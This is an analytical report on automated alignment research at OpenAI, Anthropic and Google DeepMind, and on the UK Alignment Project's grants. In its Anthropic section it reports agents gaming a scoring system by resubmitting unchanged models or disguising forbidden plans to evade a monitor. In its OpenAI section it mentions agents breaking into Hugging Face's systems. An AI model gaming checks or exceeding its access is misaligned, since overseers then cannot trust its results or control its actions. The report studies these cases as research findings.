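OpenAI's evidence came from its own records. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. eWeek points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

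OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The published rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which may make the agents look more reliable than they are.

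Leike and Sutskever wanted a system built for alignment research, and they gave themselves until July 2027 to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI now wants a system that can advance both alignment and deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Its target date is March 2028, eight months after the old deadline.

OpenAI defends the broader goal by saying that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It plausibly would have the skills, since a system that can write experimental code and monitor a training run can do so for an alignment project. But OpenAI will decide how much the system is used for alignment. The same system can also make models more capable, and if it speeds up both kinds of work equally, alignment researchers will have faster tools but less time before the next model, which will be harder to align. OpenAI concedes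 that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has similar worries. His *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that he hoped for a slowdown. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases Pachocki as saying that researchers can steer progress in AI and have so far largely steered it towards self-improvement, along with automated alignment researchers. If the same work produces both, it is difficult to say how much of the cost of building a general automated researcher should count as alignment spending.

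### More capable agents by November

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published an update to its *Research acceleration*. It estimated that agents now completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August.

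The Superalignment team had 25 researchers left when it closed. At the October median, that many researchers would use $60,000 worth of agents a day, or about $15 million over 250 working days. This figure is not what the agents cost OpenAI to run, and it probably leaves out most of the compute for the experiments they launch.

Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that they succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. That is a bad sign for automated alignment research, much of which consists of building situations in which a model might misbehave. According to the same article,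 OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so better models may not explain all of the rise in success rates.

The article also describes who came up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the company's most advanced models. Safety researchers credited people with all of the main ideas in their area, although models helped carry them out. Some researchers in pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, said they had developed certain solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These are the researchers' own impressions, but they suggest that agents were still assistants in OpenAI's safety research in late 2026.

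Checking the agents' work also takes time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

In a survey reported in the November update, OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to the iXBT article, 101 people took part. The trade was hypothetical, and the answers describe research at OpenAI in general rather than alignment research specifically. Still, they suggest that coding agents are a large part of a research team's resources there, which a count of people and chips alone would miss.

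### How much goes to alignment

There is no known public figure for the share of OpenAI's automated research that goes to alignment, whether in compute, money or agent labour. The company has published several related figures, but none can substitute for it.

In September OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of activity, using categories such as designing research, building code and analysing results. Every category had grown since January, though high-level planning remained a very small part. The categories don't show what the work was for, so fixing a bug in an alignment experiment and fixing one in a commercial model would both count as building code.

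According to the November update, the documented workweeks that researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, as OpenAI hired new people and existing staff moved over. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at OpenAI. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

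The 77% growth in safety and alignment workweeks doesn't show what share of all workweeks they made up. If they had been 10% of the total in January and the other areas had stayed the same size, their share would have risen to about 16%. If the other areas had also grown by 77%, it would still be 10%. The share probably did rise, given the size of the increase, but the starting share is missing. The figure also measures human effort rather than AI labour, and it covers all safety and alignment work, including whatever staff did in response to the break-in. OpenAI has funded outside researchers through the Alignment Project, a grant fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, but that doesn't show how it divides its own resources.

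The September report contains one partial figure for compute. After discovering the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on models in the Astra class went to testing safety and security improvements. These experiments used only part of the company's compute, and the restrictions had sharply reduced that part. Testing whether agents can escape from their training environment is also closer to security than to automated alignment research.

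On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted work on the model further. In the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Nobody had reserved the freed chips for safety, and researchers had found other uses for them. OpenAI expects this to happen whenever new controls free up compute. Slowing down work on the most capable model therefore gives alignment researchers more compute only if the company also decides to give them the freed chips.

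## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: alignment research done by agents inside the labs

Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner left OpenAI in 2024 and have since worked on automated alignment research at Anthropic. OpenAI's figures describe its research in general, but Anthropic has also published what it costs to have agents work on particular alignment problems. Google DeepMind has published much less on the subject.

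Anthropic's published projects are small. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that retrains models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes the experiment in which nine agents spent 800 hours on weak-to-strong generalization. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's with proper supervision. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week.

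A third, larger project followed in August. The three papers have eight different authors in total, and all three projects came at least partly out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a fellowship for safety researchers. Other staff may work on automation without publishing, so eight is a minimum for the number of people working on it.

### Ten failures to fix

In the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task with a clear measure of success, which was to retrain a small model so that it showed less of one particular fault. They later changed the paper's title from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate because researchers could already measure every fault in the study with public benchmarks.

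| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model the agents retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Does harm or secretly acquires resources for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
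| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
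| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

These models have 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the usable model with the most room to improve. That is a sensible way to test a repair method, but it made large gains easier to get than on a model that already behaves fairly well.

### How the agents worked

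Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods, with enough detail to reproduce each one. Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel on the same failure. Their briefing defined the failure, named the benchmarks and gave the untrained model's score on each, but contained no test questions.

In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searched the web, and ranked a few candidate methods. It wrote a short paper on the top-ranked method before testing it, so that it could not invent a rationale afterwards. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted its findings and code to a forum that the other four agents could read. The agents continued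 for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving.

The monitor, which also ran on Opus 4.8, rejected any method that used benchmark data or trained the small model on a stronger model's output. Without the second rule, an agent could have trained the small model to imitate Claude. Most methods instead built their training data from the small model's own answers.

The agents' methods were not very original. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel. In the open-ended tests, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

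### How Anthropic scored success

For each benchmark, the score is the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a method fails to improve one of the benchmarks at all, its overall score is zero.

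The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in tests with Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model to invent adversarial scenarios and try to draw out bad behaviour over several turns.

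The check for side effects was much weaker. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualified a method only if the margin of error around its score lay entirely below the untrained model's. With the number of questions they used, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. Anthropic's summary claims that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", while the paper says only that they "largely" preserved them.

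A monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Others copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor also ran on the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots.

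### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented and scored these ideas the same way as the agents' methods.

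The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers, unlike the agents, could not see how their ideas performed and try again. The agents tested roughly 150 methods for each failure.

This matters a lot because on three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the side-effect check. A researcher who learned that an idea had made the model worse at mathematics might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

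Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The human ideas benefited much less because there were only about four per failure.

One of Anthropic's charts makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closing 20%. The researchers' figure is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents' figure is the result they achieved after choosing among many attempts. Anthropic reports on the same page that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That proposal must therefore have closed about 65% of the gap if "20% better" means 20 percentage points, or about 71% if it means a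 relative improvement.

Chen and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that people could choose or build the benchmarks, agents could search for promising methods, and people could refine what the agents found.

In another test, they gave agents a researcher's idea as a starting point in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that people may not need to supply the ideas. However, all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so they still had human ideas to work from.

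### What a run costs

Running an agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour in API inference, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours make 240 agent-hours, or $960, so all ten failures would have cost at most $9,600 in inference. Training 1,601 models for half an hour each would have taken about another 800 hours of H200 time.

Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long searches on larger open models, with 12 agents each. If the agents ran continuously, the two searches together used 4,032 agent-hours and cost about $16,000 at the same rate. They may have used more AI labour than the ten main runs combined.

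The April experiment cost $22 per agent-hour, more than five times as much, but that price includes model training as well as tokens. Its agents also worked on a different problem, so the difference does not show that AI labour became five times cheaper between April and August.

The agents' hourly rate is 97% lower than a person's, but the total saving is proportionally smaller because somebody has to prepare the benchmarks and check the results, whoever does the research. Chen and colleagues, for example, inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand for every benchmark they considered. The following example includes that work. The number of agents, the 48 hours and the hourly rates of $4 and $150 come from the study. The example also assumes that an H200 rents for $3 an hour and that preparation and checking take a researcher 40 hours. The researcher in the right-hand column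 also gets 48 working hours and one chip to try out methods.

| Cost | Five agents | One researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a method | 240 hours at $4 = $960 | 48 hours at $150 = $7,200 |
| Chips | 240 hours at $3 = $720 | 48 hours at $3 = $144 |
| Preparation and checking | 40 hours at $150 = $6,000 | 40 hours at $150 = $6,000 |
| Total | $7,680 | $13,344 |

The agents are now 42% cheaper rather than 97%. Inference accounts for only an eighth of their total cost, so halving the price of AI labour would save just $480. If the benchmarks already existed and checking took only four hours, the agents would cost $2,280 against $7,944, or 71% less. At April's rate of $22 for tokens and training together, with 40 hours of preparation, they would be only 15% cheaper.

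These totals don't show who would find the better method, because Anthropic did not give any researcher 48 hours to iterate. They also leave out the cost of building the system that runs the agents, although Anthropic has released that system for others to use. Even so, the example shows why cheap agents don't remove the need for people. Wen and colleagues say that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment and that Anthropic has many more promising directions than people to pursue them. Agents relieve that shortage most when many runs can use the same set of benchmarks.

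### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In an experiment closer to the eventual purpose of automated alignment research, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8. This version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

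The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That comparison favors the winning solution, because the normal procedure has to prepare a model for every situation its users might create, while Sonnet 5 worked on ten faults and Chen and colleagues measured only those. The early version of Opus had also already received some alignment training. The researchers have not tested whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning that a commercial model goes through.

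Training a frontier model 50 times, even on only a few thousand examples, takes far more computing power than a half-hour small-model run on one chip. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment even with enough computing power, because only Anthropic has the early version of Opus 4.8.

Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow as the problems get harder. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so an agent could test only a handful of fixes in the time it now takes to test hundreds. Other faults may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research that lacks such benchmarks.

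### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

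Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based its index of this work on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI.

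The published 26% covers alignment and capability research together, so Claude might lead half of the alignment work and a fifth of everything else, or hardly any alignment work. Anthropic also says that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, but it doesn't say how many worked on alignment.

Anthropic's compute figures are more helpful because they separate safety from other work. In the week from 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute for AI R&D went to safety. The share was about 12% for AI-driven R&D.

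Together these percentages imply that safety work was more automated than other R&D. If AI-driven work used 30 of every 100 units of R&D compute, for example, then 12% of those 30 units, or 3.6 units, went to safety. Safety received 6 units in total, so AI drove 60% of its compute. AI also drove 26.4 of the 94 units that went to other R&D, or 28%. The 30 is hypothetical, but any other figure would give the same ratio of about 2.1 between the two shares, provided that Anthropic counted AI-driven work as part of the total.

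On these figures, AI-driven safety work cannot have used more than 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, and alignment research was only part of that work. Some of the rest may have been monitoring rather than research, since an automated monitor checks every action by those 30,000 agents, and this could count as AI-driven safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6 to 12% as going to "safety monitoring", while Mint and Business Today refer to safety work more generally. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

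METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated R&D. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, and recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys. The new index uses work records, which may be more reliable than staff impressions, but Anthropic controls both the records and the models that rate them.

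Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary. The evaluators could check the ratings and perhaps find out how much of the 26% is alignment research. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell how many employees build or supervise alignment agents, how much Anthropic spends on the agents each year, or whether any of the agents' methods have gone into a model it sells.

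### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's main group for this research is its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment Team, or ASAT. Arb Research labels the team's engineering group "automated alignment research". But in a February 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind described a small engineering team that maintained the infrastructure for ASAT's researchers, and invited applicants to "speed up alignment research" by building on Google's systems. The group may have taken on more since then, or Arb Research may be using the phrase in its broadest sense, in which better research tools count as automation.

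ASAT's latest account of its own work leaves the question open. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) covers nearly two years of research, including monitoring, interpretability, debate and training methods, but it has no heading for automated alignment research and describes no experiment in which agents took an alignment project from idea to result.

Shah and Farquhar do mention two projects that automate part of the process. The team has studied agents that compare two versions of a model and quickly tell researchers how a technique has changed its behaviour. Several alignment projects have already used this work. The team has also built Gram, a system based on Petri that checks whether models try to sabotage their work and then looks for the cause. Shah and Farquhar call automated auditing very tractable, but say it is unclear whether it matters for preventing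 an existential catastrophe.

Individual researchers clearly use agents heavily. In a hiring post published alongside the July summary, Google DeepMind says that it allows applicants to use coding agents in every engineering interview and expects most who don't use them to fail. So alignment research there is probably automated in the sense that agents write much of the code.

The team cites automation mainly as a reason to align the next generation of models, and much of its planned research is on trustworthiness rather than automation. Shah and Farquhar want to prepare for Gemini models soon driving AI research themselves, and the Deep Alignment programme aims to make those models trustworthy first. According to the hiring post, the team will put more effort into this programme and into controlling models that may be misaligned, and will continue its research on supervising very powerful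 systems.

Google's team reports a shortage of people, whereas Leike's team at OpenAI struggled for compute. In the February 2025 post, Rohin Shah, who leads ASAT, wrote that none of its projects were held back by compute. He estimated that, for increases of up to 25%, adding people would do about ten times as much good as adding the same percentage of compute. Agents might ease the shortage if they can do the work of the missing people. But his estimate predates the agents that Anthropic used in 2026, which also need compute for their experiments, so the relative value of people and compute may have changed.

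Shah and Farquhar give no budget, headcount or compute figure for automation, and nothing comparable to Anthropic's figure of $4 an hour. They also say that some of the team's work is unpublished, including most of its recent research on debate. Google DeepMind's publications would therefore look much the same whether it had a few engineers building tools or a large internal programme of research agents.

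## Government-led grants: the Alignment Project

Alignment researchers outside the AI companies often depend on grants, and the Alignment Project is one of the largest funds set up for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million and AISI had chosen 60 projects. The fund covers research on alignment and on control, which means preventing AI systems from doing harm even when they try to.

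More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and helped those applicants with their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Fewer than one application in thirteen succeeded. The successful applicants come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

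### Who supplied the money

AISI leads the fund, but much of the money comes from other sources. The table lists the fund's sixteen backers and the sums that AISI, the UK government and OpenAI announced.

| Backers | Names | Sums announced |
|---|---|---|
| UK public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | None given separately |
| Canadian and Australian bodies | The two countries' AI safety institutes, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | None given separately |
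| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in cloud credits from AWS |
| Philanthropic funders and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None given separately |

The AWS figure comes from *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government's announcement of the fund. It is an upper limit on free use of Amazon's computers, and the government did not say whether the credits were part of the £15 million or additional to it.

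Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million from the £27 million fund leaves £21.4 million, so governments supplied at most 79%. If the £27 million also includes £5 million in AWS credits, they supplied at most £16.4 million, or 61%. Microsoft, Anthropic and the philanthropic funders presumably gave something too, which would make the true share lower. When an applicant asked which organisation was ultimately paying, UK AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that a coalition of partners funds the programme and that DSIT funds AISI, but it gave no split.

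OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), nearly half of the £12 million added to the fund after its launch. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that this money increases the number of already vetted projects the fund can support and does not influence the selection process. Other funders may have had more influence, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and only some funders accept applications from for-profit companies. The Alignment Project is therefore closer to a shared application process for several budgets than to a single government fund.

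### Why the average grant is not £450,000

Dividing £27 million by 60 gives £450,000 per project, but there are several reasons not to treat this as the average grant.

The first 60 projects may not have received all of the £27 million. In February 2026, AISI and the government both described the money as available for alignment research and were planning a second round for that summer, so some of it could have been meant for later applicants. By August 2026, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's web page, listed over £27 million as "awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round. Either AISI had committed the whole sum by then or it worded the claim loosely. The published limits don't settle the question, because grants start at £50,000 and 60 of them could total as little as £3 million.

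Some of the support is not cash. A grantee's package can combine money with compute credits and advice from AISI's researchers. The fund also offers venture capital from private investors to companies that commercialise alignment research, which would be an investment rather than a grant. If £5 million of the £27 million were AWS credits and the 60 projects shared the rest as cash, they would receive an average of £367,000 each.

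Even if the average is correct, few grants may be close to it. AISI gives the usual range as £50,000 to £1 million and was willing to consider larger projects. If, for example, 20 projects received £1 million each and 40 received £175,000 each, the total would be £27 million and the average £450,000, but no project would have received close to the average.

The fund is large compared with the field that McAleese counted. If employing a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £27 million pays for 270 years of work, or 135 people for two years. That is more than a fifth of the roughly 600 full-time equivalents he estimated were working in technical AI safety. Some grantees will already be in the field, so the fund will enlarge it by less than that. But AISI invited people who had never worked on alignment, and many of the projects it describes come from departments that McAleese's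 list of safety organisations wouldn't include.

The money also reaches researchers slowly. AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, after grantees report on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. For example, a two-year grant of £480,000 that starts in March 2026 and pays £20,000 for each month of work would have paid out £100,000 by the end of August, covering March to July. That is 21% of the amount committed.

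Projects also vary in length. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the rest, though it did not enforce the shorter limit strictly. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, announced a two-year grant from DSIT that supports five full-time researchers, or ten person-years of work.

### What the projects study

The fund's research agenda aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and to design systems that don't attempt them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the agenda into questions for particular academic disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. OpenAI lists computational complexity, economics and game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography among the topics covered.

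This mix is unusual for the field. Much of the alignment research in Arb Research's catalogue consists of experiments on language models, whereas the Alignment Project also seeks mathematicians and economists who may never have trained one. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the Alignment Project said that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, and that many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate because the institute's own team had worked most on those topics.

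UK AISI reports that two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, particularly want research that leads to provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason is that an alignment method has to keep working under "optimization pressure". An AI system that searches hard for a way to score well may find any loophole in a method that is plausible but unproven.

Individual projects are better evidence of where the money went than the agenda, which shows what AISI hoped to fund. AISI described three of them when it announced the awards. The ELLIS Institute described its own, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more at Stanford.

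A project counts as automation if it aims to have AI systems do a substantial part of alignment research, and as tool use if a model carries out some step, such as writing code or labelling data, toward another goal. Studying or training a model does not count as tool use, because otherwise nearly every experiment in the field would qualify.

| Project | Research area | Automation, tool use or neither |
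|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Safer model design | Doubtful |
| Mechanism and information design (Yale, MIT) | Economics | Neither |
| Precision optimisation (Stanford) | Training methods | Neither |
| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute) | Evaluations | Doubtful |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Stanford) | Theory | Neither |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Stanford) | Data on human preferences | Neither |

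None of the six projects clearly aims to automate alignment research, and none of the descriptions mentions AI tools. Some of the teams probably use coding assistants, but that would not change the projects' goals.

The four projects marked "neither" vary widely. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study the incentives around AI systems, including what happens when a designer can make a system forget things, which is rarely possible with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli work on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. They want to test a method whose results follow a known probability distribution, and then whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions. Ben Van Roy is developing a general mathematical account of how training can produce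 a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a related project on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

Scientist AI is hard to classify because the system would itself do something like research. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building it with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. If researchers used such a system to investigate alignment, that would be automated alignment research. But AISI describes the grant as work on a model that is safe by design, which would put it in neither group.

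The ELLIS Institute's project is a doubtful case for a different reason. Its researchers study whether models can tell when they are being tested, and whether they then behave better than they would in real use. People do the research, so it isn't automation. However, the institute expects AI to play a large part in aligning future AI, and it lists the safety of AI research and development among the areas its project will advance. A team that hands research to agents needs to know whether agents that behave well in tests will also behave well in real use. The project therefore fits best under research on trustworthiness.

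These six projects aren't a representative sample of the 60, because AISI chose three of them to illustrate the range of its portfolio and the other three come from institutions that publicised their own grants. Even a random sample of six would be weak evidence. If 12 of the 60 projects aimed at automation, such a sample would include none of them about a quarter of the time. Automation probably doesn't dominate the fund, but what is known about these six is compatible with a dozen automation projects.

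The organisers were interested in the subject. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, co-wrote the essay on prospects for alignment automation discussed earlier, and his AISI colleagues later warned in print that automated alignment would be harder than many expect. The fund's emphasis on debate and scalable oversight fits those concerns, since both could help people check automated research.

### Who can automate

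OpenAI funds independent researchers because it considers them well suited to conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work, including ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It sees companies like itself as uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires frontier models and a great deal of compute. OpenAI also argues that today's main methods may not scale as expected, in which case the field would need foundational work that is "uncorrelated" with what the labs are doing.

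This division leaves automated alignment research to the labs if the work needs frontier models and large amounts of compute, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that a modest grant could pay for some of it. The smallest awards, at £50,000, are worth about $67,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used. With chips at $3 an hour, the ten searches in Anthropic's August study cost at most about $12,000, so the smallest grant could have paid for all of them five times over.

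That leaves out the researchers' pay, which would use up most of a small grant. Still, the price of running agents would not stop a university group from automating this research. Theoretical work may be even cheaper to automate, since agents that look for proofs need few chips beyond those they run on. The existing rules let grantees pay for AI labour, since they may spend the money on access to software and computing.

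The fund won't, however, pay for equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends, so grantees generally have to rent their chips. AISI also pays in arrears, so a grantee must usually pay for agents and computing upfront. A large university can manage this, but a small nonprofit could struggle if a successful experiment led it to run ten times as many agents the following month. Cloud credits avoid this problem for the compute they cover.

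Access to models is a bigger obstacle. AISI says it has priority access to leading models for its own work, but the support it lists for grantees is money, cloud and API credits, investment and expert advice. API credits let researchers use a commercial model over the internet, but not unreleased versions like the one in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 experiment. A lab learns the most about aligning its next model from experiments on such versions.

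Automation could also weaken OpenAI's case for independent research. Outsiders are valuable partly because they make different assumptions and different mistakes from people at the labs. If outsiders hand much of their thinking to agents that run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, they may come to share the labs' blind spots, since copies of a model tend to make the same errors. Grantees could reduce the problem by using open models from several developers, or by choosing the questions and doing the final checks themselves. Either approach would sacrifice some of the speed that makes automation attractive.

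OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is also small compared with its own use of agents. It would pay for a year of agent use by only 12 or 13 of the company's researchers, at customer prices and the October 2026 median of $2,400 a day per researcher. If agents prove useful for alignment, the labs will probably be able to use far more of them than the fund's grantees can.

### Other public funds

AISI has run two other grant programmes, both with smaller awards. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on problems such as cyber-attacks, misuse and weak safeguards, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Systemic Safety Grants went to 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and society from AI-related risks. Each project could receive up to £200,000, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, so the grants totalled at most £4 million. Most of the work under both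 programmes is about security or resilience and falls outside alignment research.

ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, has its own programme called Safeguarded AI. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at the agency, says that research on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI would complement it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Safeguarded AI had a much larger budget than the Alignment Project at launch. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, so adding the two budgets might count some of ARIA's money twice. Adding the Canadian AI Safety Institute's budget might also cause double counting, because the institute is another backer and AISI does not state its contribution separately.

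The White House called for similar funding a week before the British launch, according to Transformer, but did not pledge any. None of these programmes has automated alignment research as its stated purpose.

### No second round in 2026

The second round did not go ahead as planned. In February 2026 AISI said that applications would open that summer, and in March its website still listed a summer opening. By August AISI said that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The team behind the fund has since left for a new organisation, Resolution. Existing grants can continue, and a two-year project that began in March 2026 would run until early 2028.

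## The proposal for $100 million grants, and whether automated work can absorb them

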